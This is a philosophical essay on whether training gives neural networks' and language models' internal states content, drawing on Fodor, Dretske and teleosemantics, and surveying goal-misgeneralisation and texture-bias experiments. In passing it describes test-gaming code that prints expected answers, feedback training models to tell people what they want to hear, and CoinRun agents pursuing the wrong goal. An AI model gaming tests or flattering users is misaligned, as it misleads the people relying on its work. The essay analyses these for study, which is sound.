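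The training signal of a neural network also corrects outputs without having any intentions. If the photograph of the cow at dusk had been in the training set with the label "cow", the horse network would have output "horse", the loss would have been high, and the algorithm would have shifted the weights towards "cow". But the loss formula only compares an output with a label, so we can't say what the signal would have been for a missing photograph until we say what label a person would have given it. If we go by what the engineers wanted, we are appealing to intentions, as in Fodor's reply about the teacher. If we go by the label a tired worker would in fact have chosen, we include that worker's mistakes about black cows in poor light.

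Some training signals do not need a label. A program can score a chess-playing network by whether it wins, or score a model's computer code by running it against a set of tests. Such a program gives a definite score even to games and code that nobody has seen, so we can run it to find out what the signal would have been in a case missing from training. People's reasons for choosing the program explain how the signal came to exist, just as a teacher's intentions explain why a child met so many clear examples. If the same program had come about by accident, it would have changed the weights in the same way. An account that mentions only the program's scores therefore meets the naturalistic condition, even though people wrote the program.

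The account may give states contents that the engineers did not want. Suppose the tests have a gap, so that code which merely prints the expected answers passes them. If a state that marks code as good formed because of its connection with a high score, it would mean something like "code that passes these tests". Marking the answer-printing code as good would then not be an error. The engineers meant the tests to pick out code that works, but on this account their intention does not affect what the state means.

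Language models in pretraining fall between the two. Their training text supplies the correct answers, but a passage that nobody has written has no next fragment, and no rule produces one. To say what the training signal would have been, we would have to say what some writer would have written next, which reintroduces the writer's intentions or slips.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, nevertheless takes a language model's standard of success from its training history, which includes both next-word prediction and reward. On the view that Williams examines, a model's internal structure represents something only if the model exploits it in a way that explains success at a task, so the view needs an account of success. Anyone who lets the training signal help to fix content has accepted Fodor's point that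 correlation alone does not fix it. That concession may be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a causal theory of content has to consider a representation's function in the larger system, and the training signal is one natural place to look for that function.

### At once or after correction

Fodor's argument and the reply about the teacher rely on different claims about what would have happened if the girl had met a fox during training. Fodor claims that the fox would have caused R at once. The reply is that after somebody corrected her, she might have been left with a state that foxes no longer set off. Both claims can be true of the same girl. In the network, producing an output and changing the weights are separate operations, and the output comes first.

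R means "dog or fox" if the immediate effect fixes content, and "dog" if the lasting effect does. The second option is more attractive, because learning consists of lasting effects. When the girl called a donkey a horse in her second week and her father corrected her, we do not usually think that what she meant by "horse" came to include the donkey.

Appealing to corrections that never happened raises a difficulty, because correction would have slightly changed the girl's state. The corrected state would plausibly have meant "dog", since foxes would no longer have set it off, but it doesn't follow that her actual, uncorrected state already means "dog". She might have started with a broad concept and acquired a narrower one. Buckner's forward-looking account lets us infer what a state means now from where correction would lead, but Dretske wanted a state's meaning to be determined by the lessons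 the learner actually had.

It is also uncertain how much a correction would have changed. A network that trains on one extra photograph of a cow at dusk might learn to tell cows from horses in bad light, or it might just learn the right answer for that photograph. In the second case, its state would still respond to horses and to every other cow at dusk. Experiments can test whether a correction spreads to similar cases, and experimenters have tried adding the missing cases to the training data. To determine content, we would still have to say how many corrections to imagine. If we imagine too few, almost every mistake remains part of the meaning, but with enough of them, and a teacher who would have insisted on it, the girl could have learned to use R for foxes alone.

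In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that is chemically different from water. The difference shows only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no human could live long enough to notice it, so no teacher could correct a pupil for calling ABC "water". Boghossian thinks the word still does not apply to ABC, because it names the kind of stuff that makes up most of our ordinary samples. If he is right, the way a pupil would use a word after every possible correction does not always match what the word means.

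### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution leaves learning out. He published it in 1987 and revised it several times. In the example that Cummins uses, shrews sometimes set off a person's "mouse" state because they look like mice. Fodor's thought is that the shrews depend on the mice. If mice did not set off the state, shrews wouldn't either, but mice could go on setting it off even if the person learned to recognise shrews. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, R means "mouse" if three conditions hold:

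1. It is a law that mice cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, it does so only because mice do, and mice do not cause R because of it.
3. This dependence holds at one time, so that breaking the connection between mice and R would immediately break the others.

The theory gives "mouse" as the content here, not "mouse or shrew". It also allows for concepts that really are broad, since a state that responds to both A and B means "A or B" if neither connection depends on the other. It deals naturally with a question like "What animal did the cat bring in?", which can set off R only because R is already connected with mice. The theory does less well with an electrode in the brain, which could presumably cause R whether or not mice did, so that the second condition fails.

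The third condition keeps the learner's history out. A bell can make a dog salivate because food once did, but salivation does not mean "food". Cummins has a more elaborate case. The children of a certain tribe must learn to catch a mouse, because the tribe needs one for a potion. Mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations, so a girl called Broomhilda practises on shrews. Shrews set off her state only because the training is for catching mice, and mice would set it off only because she practised on shrews. Each connection depends on the other. The theory therefore seems to imply that her state means "shrew or mouse", although Cummins thinks that it means "mouse" and that she is wrong about the shrews. Fodor's answer was that only her present dispositions count, however she came to have them. Cummins found this rather ad hoc. (Broomhilda is no easier for Dretske, since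 every one of her lessons involved a shrew.)

Fodor could not leave history out of his theory entirely. ABC and water cause the same state in all circumstances that people can reach, so neither connection depends on the other in the one-sided way the theory requires. To exclude ABC, Fodor added that a state can mean only things that have actually caused some of its tokens. Boghossian objects that unicorns have never existed, so on this condition nobody could have a simple concept of unicorns. The condition also fails if our lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC. ABC would then meet the condition, having caused a few of our thoughts about water, yet it seems to be an impurity in the water, like fool's gold in a heap of gold.

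Cummins's main reply concerns the shrews and mice themselves. Both cause R by way of a mousey look, so the connections could break in several places.

| What changes | Do mice still cause R? | Do shrews still cause R? |
|---|---|---|
| A mousey look no longer causes R | No | No |
| Shrews no longer look mousey | Yes | No |
| Mice no longer look mousey | No | Yes |

Fodor's account requires that if mice didn't cause R, shrews wouldn't either. This holds if the mousey look stops causing R. He also needs it to be false that if shrews didn't cause R, mice wouldn't either, so he has to suppose that shrews stop looking mousey, perhaps because the person has learned to tell them apart. If he supposed in both cases that the mousey look stopped causing R, the two causal links would depend on each other equally. He also has to ignore the possibility that mice stop looking mousey, for instance because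 of a disfiguring disease, since shrews would then still cause R even though mice didn't.

Cummins admits that he has no knock-down argument against choosing a different change for each question, but he objects that doing so leaves Fodor with a technical formula that may match the right contents without explaining them. It is hard to believe that a thought is about mice *because* of such a carefully chosen pair of suppositions. Fodor cannot easily dismiss a disease among mice as far-fetched, since it is no stranger than a change in how somebody's brain responds to a mousey look. The natural reason to set it aside is that R is for mice, and shrews are connected to R only because they look like mice. Artiga presses this point against asymmetric dependence as well as against Prinz. If R means "mouse", that explains why its connection to shrews should depend on its connection to mice, but Fodor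 wanted the dependence to explain the meaning.

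## Whether training gives a language model's states content, and about what

On Dretske's account of recruitment, unlike Fodor's theory, a state's history determines its content. Several philosophers have applied theories of this kind to language models. Suppose researchers find that a pattern of activations in a language model, P, becomes strong whenever the model processes text about Paris. Training may have given P content, much as conditioning gave content to the rat's state that responds to the light. If it did, P could be about the word "Paris", what people believe about Paris, or the city itself.

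### How far training resembles reinforcement

P would have formed gradually. Early in pretraining, the model receives a passage that mentions the Louvre and ends "they took a boat along the", and assigns almost no probability to the next word, "Seine". The loss is high, so the algorithm changes the weights a little. Some of the changes make a group of activations slightly stronger after words like "Louvre", and others make those activations raise the probability of "Seine". Thousands of passages about Paris have similar effects, until the activations reliably indicate text about Paris and largely control the model's predictions in such text. Training would not have given this control to activations that merely correlated with an even number of commas.

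Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, conclude that training meets the requirement that representations come from some process of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of functions from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts pumping blood and so helping animals survive. Learning can also give functions to states within the life of one system, as in Dretske's account of the rat. So if training kept P because P carried a certain piece of information, carrying that information is P's function. Philosophers call theories that explain content through functions teleosemantic.

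Experiments on a small model called Othello-GPT show that a model can form a state that both carries information and controls its output. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a separate, simpler network, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe could succeed by recovering the list of moves and computing the board from it, even if the model did not use the board. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the activations to correspond to a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

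The analogy with animal learning is imperfect, because the rat's state indicated the light before conditioning began, while P did not indicate Paris text before training. The same small changes to the weights made P a sign of Paris text and gave it control over predictions at the same time. The analogy seems repairable, since at each step the partly formed P already correlated slightly with Paris text, and that correlation explains why the next change strengthened it.

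Another difference is that food benefits a rat, whereas a low loss does not benefit a model. Whether this matters depends on the theory. Williams sets out Shea's view that three kinds of process can make an outcome count as success: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Learning from feedback requires only that feedback made the behaviour more likely because of its outcome, and training a model meets that requirement.

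Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more sceptical. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data, from a representation in a stronger sense, which the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what the representation is about. A representation in this sense must also be able to fail by the system's own standards, not only by an observer's. Wu thinks Dretske's account runs into trouble where learning is supposed to turn an indicator into a representation, because a system can learn to respond to an indicator only if it is already organised in the right way. P is certainly a statistical encoding. Whether it is more than that depends on what counts as the model's own standards. Requiring the model to be able to notice the failure seems too strict, because then the rat that presses the lever because of a reflection may not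 be misrepresenting anything either, at least until no food arrives. If a standard left over from training is enough, P can meet the condition.

A theory that relies on history also has the odd consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on these theories his thoughts about Paris have no content. The paper reports Shea's answer that Swampman would acquire content as he began to learn from feedback. A file of random numbers could likewise happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. Running it would produce the same sentences about Paris, but its P would have no content, and while its weights stayed fixed, it could not acquire any by learning from feedback. Supporters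 of these theories generally accept such consequences, because the same reliance on history allows a state to keep its meaning when it misfires.

### The case for text

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory asks what the embeddings learned by Word2Vec represent. Word2Vec, an influential algorithm from 2013, learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other. Mallory uses Ruth Millikan's theory that a representation's content depends on its "consumer", the part of the system that uses it. Roughly, on this theory, a representation describes whatever has to be the case for its consumer to do its job in the normal way.

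The consumer of the embedding for "Paris" is the part of Word2Vec that predicts neighbouring words. This part does its job if "Paris" tends to occur near "France" and "Seine", so Mallory concludes that the embedding describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. Embeddings are also what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. A bee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and sends other bees there. The embedding for "Paris" presumably directs the algorithm to predict "France" and "Seine".

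Mallory's account is consistent with a well-known property of embeddings that may seem to count against it. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". On Mallory's account, changing one embedding into another does correspond to a change in what they represent. But the change is from facts about the contexts of "king" to facts about the contexts of "queen", so the algorithm need not have learned anything about monarchs and their sexes.

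P is further from the input than an embedding, and it responds to whole passages. But a similar argument applies to it:

1. P's content is the condition that explains why training kept P.
2. The loss in pretraining depends only on the probability that the model gave to the next fragment of text.
3. So training kept P because P carried information about which fragments follow which.
4. So P is about text.

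Williams gives a good reason for accepting the second step. If the likeliest continuation of a passage is false, the training procedure doesn't register that it is false. Pretraining can even make a model less confident of the truth. Suppose a certain café in Paris opened in 1720, and that of every hundred passages that give the date, 92 say 1720 and 8 say 1700. The loss on each passage is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the date in that passage. A model that gives 0.92 to "1720" and 0.08 to "1700" has an average loss of

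−(0.92 ln 0.92 + 0.08 ln 0.08) ≈ 0.28.

A model that gives the true date a probability of 0.99 and the false one 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.38. Further training on these passages would move the true date's probability back towards 0.92, so the model learns to match the mixture of truth and error in the text.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (2026), an ICML paper, extends this conclusion to language models in general. It argues that the requirement about selection history is harder to meet than people thought, and that a pretrained model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together.

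One objection is that the text itself depends on the world. Writers put "Seine" near "Paris" because the river runs through the city, so the river also helps to explain why training kept P. A similar argument to one of Dretske's might also apply. He argued that a state is not about patterns of light on the retina, because the list of its triggers keeps growing. P has many triggers, including "the French capital", "the City of Light" and the names of Paris in other languages, and it would be odd to say that P is about a list of phrases. But this shows only that P is about whatever unites the phrases, which could be a topic in people's writing rather than the city itself. Also, once the weights are fixed, training can't add new phrases to the list.

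Training would have produced the same P if the Seine had dried up a century ago and everyone had gone on writing as before. If the river had stayed where it is but everyone had written that Paris stands on the Rhine, P would have raised the probability of "Rhine". Pretraining follows the text in both cases, which is strong evidence about what training is sensitive to. It does not quite settle what P is about, because the best way to predict text might be to keep track of something other than the text.

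### How prediction might lead to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state is about something in the world when it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that language models meet the first condition easily, because people write the training text and the world affects what they write. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still be about it because we learned of it from other people. In the same way, P is connected to Paris through millions of people who have been there or have read about it. Williams is more doubtful about using such connections to fix content, since people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false. A passage about Paris is rarely evidence that Paris is nearby. This is a problem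 for Dretske's 1981 definition, which requires a probability of 1, but perhaps less of a problem for a theory that accepts looser connections.

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next fragment, from any ultimate functions that it serves by doing so. In 2023 they relied mainly on human feedback to supply functions that involve the world. A revision in 2025 added a bolder argument that pretraining could sometimes supply them too:

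1. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations.
2. A model with limited capacity therefore predicts text more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation than if it memorises the descriptions.
3. So training favours states that track the situation.
4. Training kept those states because they track it, so tracking it is their function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT as their main evidence. Training rewarded the model only for predicting moves, but the model developed activations that track the board. They admit that Othello is a special case because it has exact rules and a fixed set of pieces and positions. They claim only that pretraining has this effect in limited domains.

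The evidence from Othello is also weaker because the rules and the list of moves determine the board position, even if there is no physical board. The activations that track the board also track a complicated fact about the transcript, namely which moves could legally come next. So the experiment shows that a model can do much more than count which moves occur together, but it doesn't show that the model's states are about anything other than transcripts. Facts about Paris are different, because text can't make it true that the café opened in 1720.

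The argument from efficiency also has a gap when we apply it to P. Passages about Paris have their writers' *beliefs* about Paris in common, and those beliefs explain the passages most directly. If everybody wrongly believes that the café opened in 1700, a model that compresses their writing well will store 1700. Efficiency may therefore give a model states that are about writers' beliefs, and not just their words, without giving it states about the city. Where the beliefs are true, as they usually are for a subject like the location of Paris, the argument gives us no way to tell whether the model's states are about the beliefs or the world.

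Williams instead appeals to structure. The relations among a model's activations sometimes match relations in the world. For example, models trained on text represent colour words so that words for similar colours have similar activations. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find and prove little. A match can ground content only if the model's processing is sensitive to the relations among the activations and the match helps to explain why the model succeeds. Differences in colour among a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but that match would fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

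On sensitivity, Williams discusses work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?". At certain layers, the models they studied added roughly the same list of numbers to the activations whatever the country, and this changed the answer from the country to its capital. When the researchers added the list from the Poland case to the activations in other cases, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So at least some models seem to use relations between activations, though the mechanism is clearly more complicated than one addition.

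Whether the match explains success depends on what counts as success. Williams illustrates this with a case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams takes the standard of success from training, so a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text.

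Williams points out that a model whose task concerns text could still have internal states about the world. Someone whose job was to predict tomorrow's headlines would do well to follow events. Suppose a model has to continue a story in which a character is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then introduce the mistakes such a character would make. The state that stores the real capitals would be about the world, even though the prediction is about text. So the fact that the loss depends only on text doesn't settle the dispute in Mallory's favor. To conclude that P is about text, we also need to know how the model uses P.

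Williams proposes an experiment to find out. People may well mention Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than they mention either country with its capital, Canberra or Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better match either the real capitals or the frequencies in text, and see which change improves its predictions more. For P, they could compare what is true of Paris with what people usually write about it. Chen and colleagues have done half of such an experiment. When they shifted activations away from those corresponding to a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming its country. But they did not test an adjustment based on frequencies in text. They also scored answers by whether they were true, whereas Williams thinks that a purely pretrained model's success depends on whether its answers were probable.

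### What human feedback changes

In one common method of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then use its scores to adjust the language model. They usually instruct the raters to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simplified case in which raters judge answers only by how true they are. An answer that the café opened in 1720 scores higher than one that gives 1700. Training then strengthens whatever states led to the true answer, because those states carried information about the café. On this argument, P can acquire the function of carrying information about Paris, and an answer that gets Paris wrong fails by a standard that involves the city. Williams agrees that such feedback selects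 against false or incoherent answers *because* they are false or incoherent, which pretraining never does.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model's states are about, but holds that it redirects them towards human beliefs. Raters can reward an answer for being true only if they think it is true. If they all believe the café opened in 1700, they give "1700" the better score, and training strengthens the states that led to it. The same difficulty arose with the child's father, who would have taken the cow at dusk for a horse. Goldstein and Levinstein, who do think language models represent the world, also grant that training puts no direct pressure on models to represent the truth. They describe it as training to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear".

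Those who think the model's states are about the world could reply that the world shapes raters' beliefs. Most raters believe that Paris is in France because it is, so the location of Paris explains their scores. Williams uses Shea's example of a frog to show how such an explanation can include more than the nearest cause. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, but the habit lasted because those things were mostly flies, or food. Perhaps P likewise lasted because the answers it led to were mostly true.

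The comparison doesn't obviously help, however. Food explains the frog's habit because food is what kept frogs alive. A small dark thing that was not food would have done nothing for them. In training, a false answer that the raters believe does just as much for P as a true one, and a true answer that they disbelieve does P no good at all. So the raters' belief plays the part that food plays for the frog, and the truth of the answer is more like the dark colour, something that usually goes along with what matters. For ordinary feedback, then, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* seems to have the better of the argument. (One could press further and say that the reward model's score is what matters, since the raters never see most of the answers that it scores.)

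The balance changes when the feedback depends less on what anyone believes. If raters look up each date in the city's records, the facts about the café affect the score even when they surprise the raters. Similarly, if a model books train tickets to Paris and a program rewards it only when the passenger arrives, a wrong booking earns no reward even if everyone is mistaken about the timetable in the same way. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots and learn from images, movements and the results of those movements. Some internal states in such models persist because they help bring about a certain outcome in the world. It therefore seems wrong to look for one answer that covers every model, since what a state is about depends on what the training signal was sensitive to.

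This also means that a camera or a robot body is not enough by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model could receive images and represent only patterns of pixels, if nothing in its training selected for more. A language model that sends commands to a robot doesn't gain new contents just because another part of the system moves. They also think that a model needs neither a camera nor a robot body, and they reject the objection that a model's contents cannot be its own if they depend on people. Nearly everything most people know about uranium also depends on other people. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which kind of connection to the world matters, but maintains that how models could have it is still an unsolved problem.

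P probably formed in pretraining and then survived fine-tuning. If pretraining gave it the function of carrying information about text, it is unclear whether a few weeks of feedback replaced that function or added another. Feathers, similarly, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly, and it seems natural to say that a wing feather now has both functions. P could also have more than one function, and then a single occurrence of P might be correct by one standard and wrong by another.

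### Fluent falsehoods

Suppose a user asks a language model when a café opened, and the model answers in a well-formed sentence that gives a date other than the true one, 1720. Whether the answer counts as a mistake depends on the standard that training established for the model's states.

| The model's answer and the circumstances | Standard: text | Standard: raters' beliefs | Standard: the world |
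|---|---|---|---|
| "1700"; most writers and all the raters believe 1700 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| "1700"; most writers say 1700, but the raters have checked | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| "1720"; most writers and all the raters believe 1700 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Fluent false answers, which people call hallucinations, often involve no error in predicting text. A pretrained model gives probabilities, and a program then picks a continuation partly at random. If 8 per cent of passages give the wrong date, a model that predicts perfectly will lead to the wrong date in about 8 per cent of its answers. All of those answers are errors about the world, but none shows a fault in the model's predictions of text. Such errors don't imply that the model's states lack content. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a model can hallucinate and still have states about the world, since a state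 may have a function that it sometimes fails to perform.

A model can give a wrong answer even when P is working properly. If it gives the wrong date for the café, P may still be correct, since the passage is about Paris and some other state may have supplied the date. To find a case where P misfires, we need a passage that makes P strong but isn't about the city. A retelling of the Trojan War mentions Paris, the prince who carried off Helen, and in a fairly crude model the name might be enough to make P strong. If P is about the city, it misrepresents this passage. If P is about the contexts in which the word "Paris" occurs, it is correct, because this is one of them. If P means something like "text that is likely to go on to mention France", it is wrong because the retelling is unlikely to do so.

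### Meaning from the linguistic community

Whatever P is about, "The café opened in 1700" is an English sentence, and a reader who believes it will have a false belief about a café. Some philosophers think we should start from this fact. They hold that the word "Paris" in a model's answer names the city for much the same reason as in a letter or a newspaper, which is that a community of speakers uses it that way.

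Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, favour externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system. Their example is an imaginary system called SmartCredit. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's layers and weights, but she can't find the answer in them. Cappelen and Dever draw on Kripke's account of names, in which somebody first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers refer to that thing because they got the name through a chain of other speakers, even if they know little about it or are mostly wrong about it. Similarly, they hold that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because a causal history connects it with people who were already assessing credit risk.

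This approach gives a simple account of a language model's fluent falsehoods. The model's "Paris" comes from people's "Paris", so its sentence about the café is about Paris and is false, even though it was a good prediction and all the raters believed it. The approach also avoids the disjunction problem for the model, because the model's own mistakes don't help fix what the word means. The problem remains for the community, whose words must get their meaning somehow, but a theory of language models need not solve it.

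Training still matters in Cappelen and Dever's account. SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With a different training set, the bank explains, the same program might have ended up judging people's political affiliation. So training connects the system to one human practice rather than another, but on this approach it doesn't fix the content through whatever the network's states happened to correlate with.

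Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the approach. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. They do not accept the externalist reply that we can assume a model *defers* to the community, as someone who knows nothing about uranium defers to experts on what "uranium" means. If they are right, the sentence about the café means nothing until a reader takes it to mean something. That is hard to reconcile with how we treat signs. When a computer-controlled departure board shows the wrong platform, its message seems false, although nobody intended that particular message. But people did intend the board to carry messages of that kind, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could perhaps use this to explain why the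 board's messages have meaning and a model's outputs do not.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent* gives the makers of a model a larger role. Ruyant treats a language model as a scientific model, something people use to represent something else, and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate pieces of language, which its makers construct. The language model's answers are then mostly fictitious members of that class. On this view, the answer about the café is a mistake if the makers' standards rule out such answers. This makes good sense of how companies judge their products, but it relies on the makers' purposes, so it could not meet the naturalistic condition.

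The community can settle what a model's sentences mean without settling what P is about, because nobody speaks a language in which P is a word. P helps to produce "Seine" and "croissant" as well as "Paris", so the words it helps to produce do not single out Paris as what it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain meaning in the opposite direction, with outputs getting their meaning from the internal states that produce them. The two accounts can therefore disagree about a single answer if the community's usage makes the sentence a false claim about the city, but every state that led to it was about text and correct.

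In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien". Training on text, or for reward, may favour distinctions that no human language marks. P might respond to most of what we would call text about Paris, to certain passages about Brussels, and to nothing about the Paris suburbs, because this grouping lowers the loss. Then neither "Paris" nor "text about Paris" would correctly describe its content, and a response to Brussels that looks like an obvious mistake might be what training selected.

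## Experiments on what networks learn from ambiguous training data

The horse network could have achieved low loss by responding either to horses or to large animals on grass. We could find out which by showing it a horse on a beach. In many experiments of this kind, researchers train a network on data in which two properties occur together, then test it on data in which they don't, to see which property the output follows. Some also train other networks with a few examples in which the properties occur separately, to see whether the result changes.

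### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent is a network that chooses moves and receives rewards. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so they all differ, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the tests it could lie anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this result to illustrate "goal misgeneralisation", in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

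An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the result needs a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that did nothing but move and jump to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped again and again at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (The researchers' company was promoting a remedy for the problem, but their result agrees with the earlier one.)

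"Ran to the end" could mean that the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities too, by letting the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so its moves followed the direction rather than the wall. But the agent also has a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps to train the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The two components were trained on the same levels with the same reward, yet they responded to different things, neither of which was the coin. An account of content therefore has to specify which of the agent's states it is about.

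When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests, and randomizing a larger share of levels increased this effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere, although they had never encountered one on the left. Other games need more variety. In a maze where cheese always lay in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

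These runs address a question similar to Fodor's, about what would have happened if a missing input had occurred during learning, though they test the input's lasting effect rather than its immediate one. They show that adding a few levels to training can change which property controls the agent's moves, but not that an agent trained without those levels already had a state about coins.

It is also hard to infer the content of a state from the property that controls the agent's moves. Saying that some state of the first agent means "right" because its moves follow that direction assumes that a state means whatever causes it, as the simple causal account did. Recruitment doesn't clearly settle the content either. Going right was rewarded in training because the coin was there, much as pressing the bar in Stich's version of the rat's box was rewarded because a switch was closed. Both the direction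 and the coin help explain the agent's success, since it found the reward by going right and the reward was there because of the coin. Moving the coin after training can show which of the two the agent's behaviour follows, but it can't show which gives the state its content.

### Which property wins

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma: if two substantially different goals are indistinguishable in training, many ways of training may produce a system that pursues the unintended one outside training. The lemma doesn't predict which goal a given system will pursue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

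Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually outweighing colour. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Crosses had the strongest effect on what an agent went for later, and the colour black had the weakest. So whether networks favour colour or shape seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes.

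The order of training also mattered. Most of the agents learned to find one object and then a second, and after the second stage they were still attracted to what they had learned to seek in the first. For example, if an agent learns to find red crosses and then red rings, redness already leads it to the rings. It therefore develops a much weaker preference for the ring shape than it would have if the first object had been another colour. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. A list of everything a network was trained on may therefore not be enough to work out what it responds to, at least for simple agents like these.

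The same question arises about shape and texture in photographs, since an animal shaped like a cat nearly always has a cat's fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

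Problems with the test make this a less clear case than it looks of the data deciding which property controls the response. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin in such pictures fills the background as well as the cat, and often includes bits of outline. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away much of the texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its usual accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28 per cent.

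Both results may be right. A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still need local shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. In that case, there is no single answer to which property the network responds to, because putting two properties in conflict measures something different from removing one of them. It would be rash to infer what the network represents from either test alone.

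### Same data, different networks

Networks trained on the same data can still respond differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, a number that determines things such as the starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested them on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

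| Test photographs | Average accuracy (per cent) | Standard deviation across the 50 networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

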